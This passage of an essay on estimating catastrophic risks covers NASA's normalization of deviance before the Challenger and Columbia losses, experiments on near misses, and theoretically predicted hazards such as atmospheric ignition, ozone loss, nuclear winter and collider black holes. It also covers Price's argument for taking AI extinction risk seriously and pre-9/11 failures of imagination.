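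Woo's example of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami requires more steps of reasoning. In 1999, scientists studying coral reported that an 1833 earthquake off Sumatra might have reached magnitude 9.2. Most of its tsunami had gone harmlessly into the open ocean. If analysts had imagined the same earthquake 1,000 kilometres to the northwest, their scenario would have included a tsunami heading for Sri Lanka and India, much like the one that killed 230,000 people in 2004. Woo argues that even an improvised warning system could have saved lives, since the wave took two hours to reach southern India.

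Woo also reconstructs a path from earlier events to the attacks of 11 September 2001. In October 1999 an EgyptAir pilot flying out of New York deliberately crashed his airliner into the Atlantic. In progressively worse versions of this event, the plane could have crashed nearer the coast, over the city, or into a skyscraper. According to one account that Woo cites, Osama bin Laden had the same idea when he heard about the crash. In 1994, French commandos had stopped a plot to fly a hijacked airliner into the Eiffel Tower after a tip from an informant. Woo puts the chance that the informant would have failed at 10 per cent or more, but this is a guess, unlike the figure for Nepal.

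Woo traced the paths to the 2004 tsunami and the 11 September attacks knowing that both had happened. An analyst in 1999 would have faced many thousands of possible variations on past events, most of them leading to disasters that have still not happened. The search also has to start from something in the historical record. Woo concedes that without evidence of the 1833 earthquake, the search could not have pointed to the 2004 tsunami.

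## How near misses come to be taken as evidence of safety

When a reactor has a mishap that ends well, American regulators calculate how close it came to melting down. But in many organisations, each time a dangerous fault does no harm, people become more confident that it never will. NASA made this mistake before losing the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and again before losing Columbia in 2003.

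### The O-rings on Challenger

Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was a stack of segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings in each joint to keep hot gas from escaping. The designers did not expect gas to damage the rings, but it eroded one on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and the shuttle kept flying.

In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decisions that followed. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) reports that she had expected to find managers breaking rules to keep to a schedule, but learned from the archives that they had consistently followed NASA's procedures. She called the process she found the normalization of deviance. Engineers judge an anomaly acceptable, it happens again without causing a disaster, and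 the accepted damage becomes the standard for judging the next case. Engineers then compare a slightly worse anomaly with the last one, when they should compare it with the original design. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) likens this growing body of accepted experience to an "elastic waistband".

In January 1985 a shuttle took off after three exceptionally cold nights on the launch pad. Hot gas eroded the first O-ring in a joint and reached the second, so the joint had nearly failed. But the erosion was no worse than on some earlier flights, the second ring was undamaged, and Florida was unlikely to be so cold again. Engineers wanted to test how cold affected the rings, but the tests had low priority because NASA had already classed the problem as an acceptable risk.

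A year later, on the evening before Challenger's launch, forecasters predicted even colder weather. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). They could point to the damage from the previous January but lacked the test data to prove that cold had caused it. NASA's managers wanted proof that the launch was unsafe, although engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe. Thiokol's managers then voted, without their engineers, to withdraw the advice. Challenger lifted off at 36°F (2°C) and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

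### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Physicist Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, compared NASA estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

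Experience with other rockets supported the engineers' view. About 1 in 25 flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed (121 of nearly 2,900). Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature design, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that the chance of success for a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

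The shuttle's record was too short to support the managers' figure. After 24 flights without a loss, the upper bound on the risk was still about 12 per cent per flight. The chance of losing a shuttle within the first 25 flights was 22 per cent by the engineers' estimate and 1 in 4,000 by the managers'. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

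Feynman also showed how managers treated damage as a reason for confidence. In the cold launch of January 1985, gas eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. A safety factor is a reserve for unexpected loads and weak materials, and a bridge that cracks under the expected load has no reserve. The erosion also varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody understood, so it could easily be three times as deep the next time.

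He found the same drift in the main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. American aviation rules counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, and limited engines to half the time that two sample engines had run without a crack. NASA eventually allowed some blades to run for 1,375 seconds, although testers had already found a crack at that age. NASA defended this limit by arguing that only a complete fracture was a failure. By that definition no engine had ever failed, and NASA treated cracks as a maintenance issue.

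### The foam that hit Columbia

Foam insulation covered the shuttle's external fuel tank, and NASA's specifications did not allow any of it to come off and hit the shuttle. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged more than 300 of the tiles that protected the shuttle from the heat of re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found pictures of foam coming off on 65 of the 79 flights with usable images. Since the shuttle kept coming back, engineers and managers gradually came to treat the foam as a repair job between flights rather than a danger.

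The one very close call came in 1988, when debris from a booster hit the shuttle Atlantis and tore off a tile, exposing the metal beneath to the heat of re-entry. The missing tile happened to be over a thick aluminium plate that covered an antenna. The mission's commander later said that without the plate, the heat might have burned through. NASA switched to a better material for the part that had shed the debris and considered the problem solved.

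In October 2002 a piece of foam about 12 inches long broke off the left bipod ramp, a wedge of insulation near the struts that joined the shuttle to the tank. The foam dented a booster. Every earlier time NASA had noticed foam loss from the ramp, managers had declared an "in-flight anomaly", which meant someone had to fix the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. This time they only asked for a study, and let its deadline slip until after the next two flights.

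At the review before the first of those flights, a manager presented a slide of reasons to keep flying, including that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. But the slide listed only three flights on which the ramp had lost foam, and only those flights were evidence of what happened when it did. Three safe returns are compatible with a risk of disaster as high as 63 per cent each time the ramp lost foam, by the method that gives the rule of three. NASA's safety office also estimated a 99 per cent chance that the ramp would keep its foam. The estimate included the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to lose any, and left out three earlier losses from the left-hand ramp. The true rate of loss was about 10 per cent.

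On the second of those flights, in January 2003, foam from the left ramp struck Columbia's wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers asked for military cameras to photograph the wing. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need", which was hard to do without the pictures. The foam had made a hole in the wing, and Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven.

### What a damaged flight shows

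A simple calculation shows how much information NASA lost by recording these flights as successes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shuttle's design is either robust or fragile, and that the two are equally likely. A robust design comes back damaged from 5 per cent of flights and is lost on 0.1 per cent. A fragile one comes back damaged from 48 per cent and is lost on 2 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the design is fragile after one flight:

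| What the record shows | Chance if robust | Chance if fragile | Chance that the design is fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe return, with no note of damage either way | 99.9% | 98% | 50% |
| Safe return without damage | 94.9% | 50% | 35% |
| Safe return with damage | 5% | 48% | 91% |
| Loss | 0.1% | 2% | 95% |

For a damaged flight, the calculation is 48/(48 + 5), or 91 per cent. If the flight is recorded only as a "success", it is 98/(98 + 99.9), or 49.5 per cent, which is barely different from the starting point. The same flight can therefore seem slightly reassuring or seriously worrying, depending on how it was recorded. In this example, a damaged flight in which nobody died is also nearly as informative as a lost one.

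The gap widens with more flights. After 24 safe returns recorded only as successes, the chance that the design is fragile falls to 39 per cent. If the record also shows that seven of the 24 came back damaged, the chance is above 99 per cent.

The example assumes that a design that suffers more damage is also more likely to be lost. If damage were equally common in both designs, seeing it would not help tell them apart. Someone who dismisses a near miss may be assuming that this kind of damage is unrelated to disaster, and should have to defend that assumption with tests or physics.

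### When survival is evidence of safety

Each safe return was still evidence in the NASA managers' favour, and the calculation includes it. Of the flights on which something goes wrong, the fragile design is lost on 2 in 50 and the robust one on about 1 in 51. Surviving the damage therefore favours the robust design by a factor of only 1.02, while the damage itself favours the fragile design by a factor of about ten.

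Survival is strong evidence only that the damage is not usually fatal. Before Columbia's last flight, six shuttle flights had lost foam from the left ramp and returned safely, although NASA had noticed only four of these losses. If such a loss destroyed the shuttle half the time, the chance of six safe returns would be 1 in 64, so the record is good evidence against a risk that high. If it destroyed the shuttle 1 time in 20, the chance would be 74 per cent. The six safe returns are therefore only weak evidence that the risk was zero rather than 1 in 20, and 1 in 20 is far too high for a crewed spacecraft.

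The earlier cases must also resemble the next one. A foam strike on a booster does not show what a strike on a wing would do, and NASA had never tested that. Flights that survived damage would have been stronger evidence of safety if engineers had understood the cause of the damage and had seen it stay about the same size, well short of the point of failure. O-ring erosion met neither condition. Engineers had a formula for it, but some measurements were twice as high as the fitted curve and others half as high.

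The same reasoning applies to false alarms of nuclear attack, which some people cite as proof that the safeguards work.

### Experiments on near misses

Management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people make this mistake without schedule or budget pressure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), they asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space project. Depending on the version, the manager's decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which only luck prevented the failure. People rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different.

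This fits a broader habit of judging decisions by their results. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated a well-known 1988 experiment on medical decisions, with 692 participants rather than the original 20. They too found that people rated the same decision more favourably when it had turned out well.

Dillon and Tinsley then looked at what people do after a near miss. Students ran a simulated rover, with payoffs at stake, and had to weigh the risk of damaging its wheels. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group made riskier choices. Its members felt safer at much the same odds, but they had not necessarily taken the near misses as evidence and lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

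How people see a near miss can reverse this effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. People took more risks when they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for people with different levels of real expertise.

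These were mostly choices on paper or on a screen, and evidence from real hurricanes is less clear. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but came ashore in North Carolina, and Hurricane Fran did the same later that summer. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied whether the false alarm over Bertha had made people less willing to evacuate for Fran and found no such effect, as Dillon notes in *Close encounters*. The people they studied had lived through the storm and the warnings, whereas participants in an experiment may know only what they read in a paragraph.

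### Objections to Vaughan's account

If Vaughan is right that everyone followed the rules and the danger came to look normal, it is hard to hold anyone responsible. Feynman was less forgiving of managers, who he thought might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect its funding or been astonishingly out of touch with their engineers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board largely adopted Vaughan's explanation but insisted that individuals remained accountable. Vaughan worked on the investigation, so the board's agreement is not independent support for her theory.

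Her account also explains some people's behaviour better than others'. Several booster engineers never came to see the erosion as normal, and they wrote increasingly worried documents before Challenger's launch. They lost the argument because managers had the authority to overrule them, so the problem was one of power as much as perception. The Board found no similar series of documents about foam before Columbia's last flight. In this respect, Vaughan's theory fits Columbia better than Challenger, the accident she devised it to explain.

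Feynman compared the launches to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot gives little reassurance about the next. The Board objected that someone playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, while people at NASA believed that each launch was safe. That is a fair point about blame, but Feynman was making a point about evidence. A player who wrongly believes the gun is empty still learns very little about the danger from surviving one shot.

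A harder problem is that Vaughan started with a disaster and worked backwards. Tinsley writes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses. Even if all of them did, this would not show how often a near miss leads to a disaster. Shuttles came back with many anomalies, and NASA grounded the fleet for some of them, including faulty wiring. To measure how dangerous normalization is, researchers would also have to count the anomalies organisations accepted that never hurt anyone.

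### Whether reporting systems help

Because near misses are easy to overlook, many industries ask staff to report them. NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses in American aviation since 1976, and was already doing so when it lost the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia.

In *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, Peter Madsen, Dillon, Tinsley and another colleague used a database of anomaly reports from uncrewed missions to study what makes people at NASA report near misses. Reporting rates were higher when the organisation put more emphasis on safety and when the project had more at stake, and the two together had an additional effect. In laboratory experiments, both factors also made people more likely to tell a near miss from a success.

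The study measured reports, not accidents, so it does not show that reporting made the missions safer. Managers also cannot take a rise in reports as a rise in danger, since staff may only have become better at noticing danger. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied accidents among American airlines between 1990 and 2007 and found that airlines improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without clear signs of danger.

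Hospital staff who catch an error often correct it on the spot and tell no one, partly because such errors are so common and partly because staff fear the consequences. Reports also don't help if nobody acts on them, and some staff who report an error never hear back because managers are busy with day-to-day work and with errors that harmed patients.

Feynman found one part of the shuttle programme that handled harmless errors well. A separate team tested the flight software as a suspicious customer would. If the team found an error, the programmers treated it as seriously as a failure in flight and studied how it had arisen. The team had found only about six such errors in the history of the programme. But managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests, which they considered expensive and unnecessary so late in the shuttle's life.

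## Hazards predicted from theory before any harm

Scientists have used physics, chemistry or biology to identify a few possible catastrophes before anyone had seen even a minor incident or near miss. Others have used the same kind of reasoning to show that a feared catastrophe cannot happen.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss the design of an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the explosion could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. Fusion gives off heat, which could make more nitrogen fuse, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to take a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton.

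Hans Bethe calculated that an atomic bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, because nitrogen nuclei repel each other strongly and fuse only if they collide at very high speed. But nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

In 1946, a year after the first test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a classified report. Nitrogen fusion can spread through the air only if newly heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. In very hot air, the nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays that escape through the surrounding air. The three physicists had no measurements of the reaction, so they assumed that nitrogen fuses about as readily as the size of its nuclei allows. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. They came closest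 above 100 billion degrees, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains, but a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed.

Compton reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million. Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* found nothing in the 1946 report that could yield such a number. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up.

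Bethe (1946) called public concern about a chain reaction in air or water "very well taken", but in 1991 he told Horgan that the idea was "absolute nonsense". Both remarks are defensible, since the question was worth asking even though the answer turned out to be no. The 1946 report ended less confidently than Bethe did, recommending more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

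### CFCs and the ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted harm from a product that was already in millions of homes. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled the contents of spray cans. They seemed ideal because they hardly react with anything. Molina and Rowland realised that this was also why they were dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere removes CFCs, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

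Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer.

Molina and Rowland had laboratory measurements of the reactions, and James Lovelock had found CFCs in the air over the remote Atlantic, but nobody had observed any ozone loss caused by them. Estimates of the eventual loss kept changing as chemists remeasured the reaction rates. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the loss at about 7 per cent in 1976, over 16 per cent in 1979 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but worldwide production continued.

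In May 1985, a year after the most reassuring of these estimates, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station at Halley had fallen by about a third. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but the software had flagged them as probable errors. The models had not predicted such a loss because they covered only reactions between gases. But in the Antarctic winter, reactions on the surfaces of icy cloud particles in the stratosphere turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight splits in spring. In 1987 researchers flew instruments into the hole and found that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide rose.

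Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs endangered the ozone layer, although their theory lacked the process that did the worst damage. Governments agreed to cut CFC production in September 1987, before scientists had finished working out the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. If governments had waited for the models' estimates to settle, they would have been relying on models that left out the most important reactions.

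### Nuclear winter

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks asked what the smoke from a nuclear war would do. Burning cities and forests would produce soot, which absorbs sunlight. If the soot rose above the rain clouds, it could stay up for months or years and leave the ground cold and dark.

A year later Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that a war of several thousand megatons could cool land to between −15 and −25°C. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the warming effect of the oceans. Three-dimensional models soon gave much milder results, and in 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider compared the likely effect to autumn. In 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells. Sagan had warned that the smoke might disrupt the weather across Asia, but it stayed in the lower atmosphere and the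 cooling was regional.

The theory of nuclear winter has since regained much of its credibility. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model to simulate the effect of 150 million tonnes of smoke in the upper atmosphere, and the average global temperature in the model fell by 7 to 8°C. Forest fires in Canada in 2017 tested a doubtful step in the theory, the claim that sunlight can warm smoke enough to make it rise. The smoke rose this way from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months. But in 2018 a team at Los Alamos calculated that the fires from a limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan would send too little soot that high to have much effect. Robock and others replied that the team had assumed too little fuel for the fires.

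Scientists have good evidence from volcanoes that particles in the stratosphere cool the ground. They know far less about how much of a modern city would burn and how high the smoke would rise. As with climate tipping points, they can test parts of the argument but not the whole.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known organisms build proteins from left-handed molecules and DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Immune systems and the natural enemies of bacteria largely recognise their targets by shape, so they might not recognise a mirror bacterium. It could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread with little to stop it.

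Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the group of scientists who warned about the danger thought that doing so was at least a decade away. Their evidence comes from mirror-image molecules, which resist the enzymes that digest ordinary proteins and tend to provoke weaker immune responses. Critics doubt that such a bacterium would find enough usable food, and some think immune systems would cope better than the group fears. A full test would require building the organism, which the group wants to prevent. Some of its members had been working towards mirror cells themselves, so the warning went against their own research.

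### Black holes and strangelets

Physicists have put a lot of work into ruling out a danger from particle colliders. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, which started up in 2008, would make a microscopic black hole that would grow until it swallowed the Earth. An earlier fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) near New York would make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

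The main reassurance about the safety of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) came from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with enough energy to match an LHC collision had hit the Earth since it formed. Each of the LHC's two main detectors was due to record about 10¹⁷ collisions, so cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth and about a billion on the Sun.

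The argument that cosmic rays show the LHC is safe has a gap, because the two kinds of collision leave their products moving at different speeds. In the LHC, two protons meet head-on, so anything they make may be almost at rest. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, and whatever it makes keeps moving at nearly the speed of light, crossing the Earth in less than a twentieth of a second. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, calculated that the Earth or the Sun would still stop a charged black hole. A neutral one would interact only through its gravity and would hit roughly one particle on its way through the Earth. Neutral black holes from cosmic rays could have been passing harmlessly through the planet for billions of years, while a slow one from the LHC might stay inside it.

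Giddings and Mangano filled this gap in the argument by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars. A white dwarf packs roughly the Sun's mass into the Earth's volume, making it dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole, which would then consume the star from inside. Yet astronomers observe white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

The LHC could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at short distances. How fast a black hole would grow depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its normal strength. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun will last. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the old white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers still observe. Every possible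 distance is in at least one of these ranges. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars.

All of this was a backup to the theoretical prediction that such a black hole would evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation. Nobody has observed Hawking radiation, but if the theory behind it were wrong, the process that would neutralise a charged black hole would probably not occur either, so the black holes would keep their charge and the Earth's survival would again be evidence of safety.

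Jaffe, Busza and colleagues listed four conditions for a strangelet disaster in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough, a collider would have to be able to make them, and their most stable form would have to be negatively charged, so that they attracted nuclei. The reviewers considered each condition unlikely. They also pointed out that the Moon, which has no protective atmosphere, has survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei, compared with the 2 × 10¹¹ collisions between gold nuclei planned at RHIC.

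A sceptic can reject this evidence too, by assuming that only gold nuclei make strangelets. The collisions of iron on the Moon would then be no evidence that RHIC's gold collisions are safe. The reviewers accepted that such assumptions defeat the bound, but replied that they do not make a dangerous strangelet more likely. RHIC's results later strengthened their case. Its collisions produced matter at over a trillion degrees, and Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of a strangelet forming there to that of making an ice cube in a furnace.

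Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, is more critical of how the case for the LHC's safety developed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 theorists showed that the LHC might. A 2003 safety report then relied on Hawking radiation, which a leading physicist questioned the next year, and physicists added the argument from dense stars in 2008. Johnson sees signs that people were looking for reasons to support a conclusion they had already reached. He also says disinterested experts are hard to find because about half the world's particle physicists use the laboratory that runs the LHC. His history is a good reason to distrust the early reports, but it doesn't show that the dense-star argument is wrong. The LHC has since run for years without producing any sign of a black hole.

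### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues, who warned that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound, also give a formula that includes the chance that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, so its probability is the sum of the two:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

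P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true, and ¬A means that A is false. Take again a reported risk of one in a billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if it is. Then

P(X) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000)

which is just over one in a million, or 1,000 times the reported figure. A better calculation that cut the reported risk to one in a trillion would leave the total almost unchanged. Checking the argument until the chance of a flaw was 1 in 10,000 would cut the total by a factor of ten.

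Flaws in a model can make its estimate of a risk too high or too low, as happened with early models of ozone depletion and nuclear winter. But if the estimate is close to zero, almost any correction will raise it.

One way to estimate P(A) is to split the argument into three parts. The theory (T) is the general science, the model (M) applies it to the case, and the calculation (C) produces the number. If mistakes in the calculation are independent of the rest,

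P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old, and his theory was wrong because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but a bad model. They neglected the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another processed them as metric.

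Ord and colleagues suggest a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error in each simple calculation, partly because hospitals get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. They also cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all were scrutinised as closely as those in top journals. These are loose comparisons for a physics paper that many experts have checked. The LHC's own history offers a closer one. A magnet assembly failed in a test in 2007 because engineers and four design reviews had missed what the director of the laboratory that built it called a "very simple balance of forces".

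The collider safety papers also contained mistakes. One team put the risk of a strangelet disaster at RHIC below 2 in 100 million over ten years, and concluded that the machine could run safely for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that if the risk were at that limit, the machine would more likely than not destroy the Earth within that time. Jaffe and colleagues said in an early version of their review that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but removed the phrase after Kent objected. Even a risk of 2 in 100 million amounts to 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion.

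*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) points out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because only survivors can look back. It argues instead from the Earth's formation date. If catastrophes were common, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. The paper concludes that planet-destroying catastrophes happen at most once per billion years. A reply, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objects that this limit holds only if the same catastrophes would also stop planets from forming, which is implausible for most of them, so this argument may be flawed too. The evidence from white dwarfs largely avoids the survivorship problem, since people on Earth would still be here to notice if distant white dwarfs were missing.

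A second argument can greatly reduce the risk that a case for safety is wrong. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If one flaw in ten comes from a shared mistake, that chance rises to about 1 in 10,000. Giddings and Mangano's case for safety is strong partly because it draws on both quantum theory and the ages of stars.

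Ord and colleagues still thought in 2008 that the LHC needed further review. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no good argument for so low a figure, but there is at least a partial one. A mistake about white dwarfs would not make the LHC dangerous unless black holes also formed there, failed to evaporate, lost their charge and grew quickly. The result depends on the chance of disaster given a flaw, which the formula does not help estimate.

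### Whether any fear now counts

If no argument is certain, someone could use the formula to justify fearing anything, including dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two tiny risks cancel out.

This works for pencils, but it depends heavily on judging what counts as a plausible mechanism. Published theories allowed the LHC to make black holes, although they also implied that the black holes would evaporate. Someone with enough imagination could probably supply a mechanism for most new experiments. Stopping an experiment may also carry remote risks, such as losing knowledge that would have prevented some other disaster, and these are even harder to estimate.

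The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and that people should take reported risks at face value. The one-in-a-billion risk then becomes about one in ten million, still 100 times the reported figure. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* argues that researchers normally ignore a hypothesis with a 1 per cent chance of being right, but that a 1 per cent chance of error is alarming when the error could destroy the planet. The paper recommends that someone act as devil's advocate and look for flaws in the case for safety.

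### Price's low bar

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) thinks that people often forget how much the stakes matter when they decide which risks deserve attention. He proposes the title of his paper, *Big Bang, Low Bar*, as a slogan for the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms already admit many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution for a similar reason.

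Price applies the principle to artificial intelligence. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and concentrate on present harms. Price replies that leading AI researchers took the danger seriously, and that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss it with the confidence required. He suggests the serious accident rate in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. He argues that people who want to set the worry aside need much stronger evidence than people who want to investigate it, though he doesn't claim to know that AI is dangerous. He also sees no need to choose between present and future risks, since regulators have to deal with both.

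The obvious objection comes from a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A mugger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but if a large enough reward always justifies acting, however small its probability, he only has to raise the offer. By the same reasoning, anyone could stop any project by describing a terrible enough outcome.

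Price accepts that this worry is reasonable but says people should consider the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. He adds that the objection is irrelevant to AI, where the probabilities that people claim are "very far from tiny". In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent. This is a good answer to the charge of mugging, but a 5 per cent chance would meet almost any threshold for taking such a risk seriously, so the case for AI risk hardly needs a specially low one. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether such estimates deserve any trust.

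The people raising the alarm are not always the experts. Most collider experts thought the machines were safe, and many of the people who worried were outsiders. Price's principle would still have justified a careful safety review, which cost very little compared with the LHC. Cancelling the LHC would have cost far more and needed a correspondingly stronger argument.

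## Methods for finding scenarios no one has thought of

Physicists could rule out a burning atmosphere because Teller had thought to ask about it. Many other dangers come from people or complicated machines, and no theory lists everything they might do. Intelligence agencies, engineers and companies have therefore developed procedures for thinking up what could go wrong.

### What officials had imagined before 9/11

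"Foresight—and Hindsight," a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, blames the attacks on failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The failure of imagination is the best known, although several officials had imagined something close to the attacks.

In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president to decide the rules for using force. They had no procedure for asking him, and the exercise ended without a solution.

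In August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among al-Qaeda's options. They judged it unlikely because hijackers who died could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Planners at NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. They dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

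None of these ideas led to anyone being assigned to deal with the danger. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never analyzed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon. The Commission believed that such an analysis would soon have shown that the plotters' main difficulty was finding someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. Analysts could then have treated flight training as a warning sign.

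### Imagination or priorities

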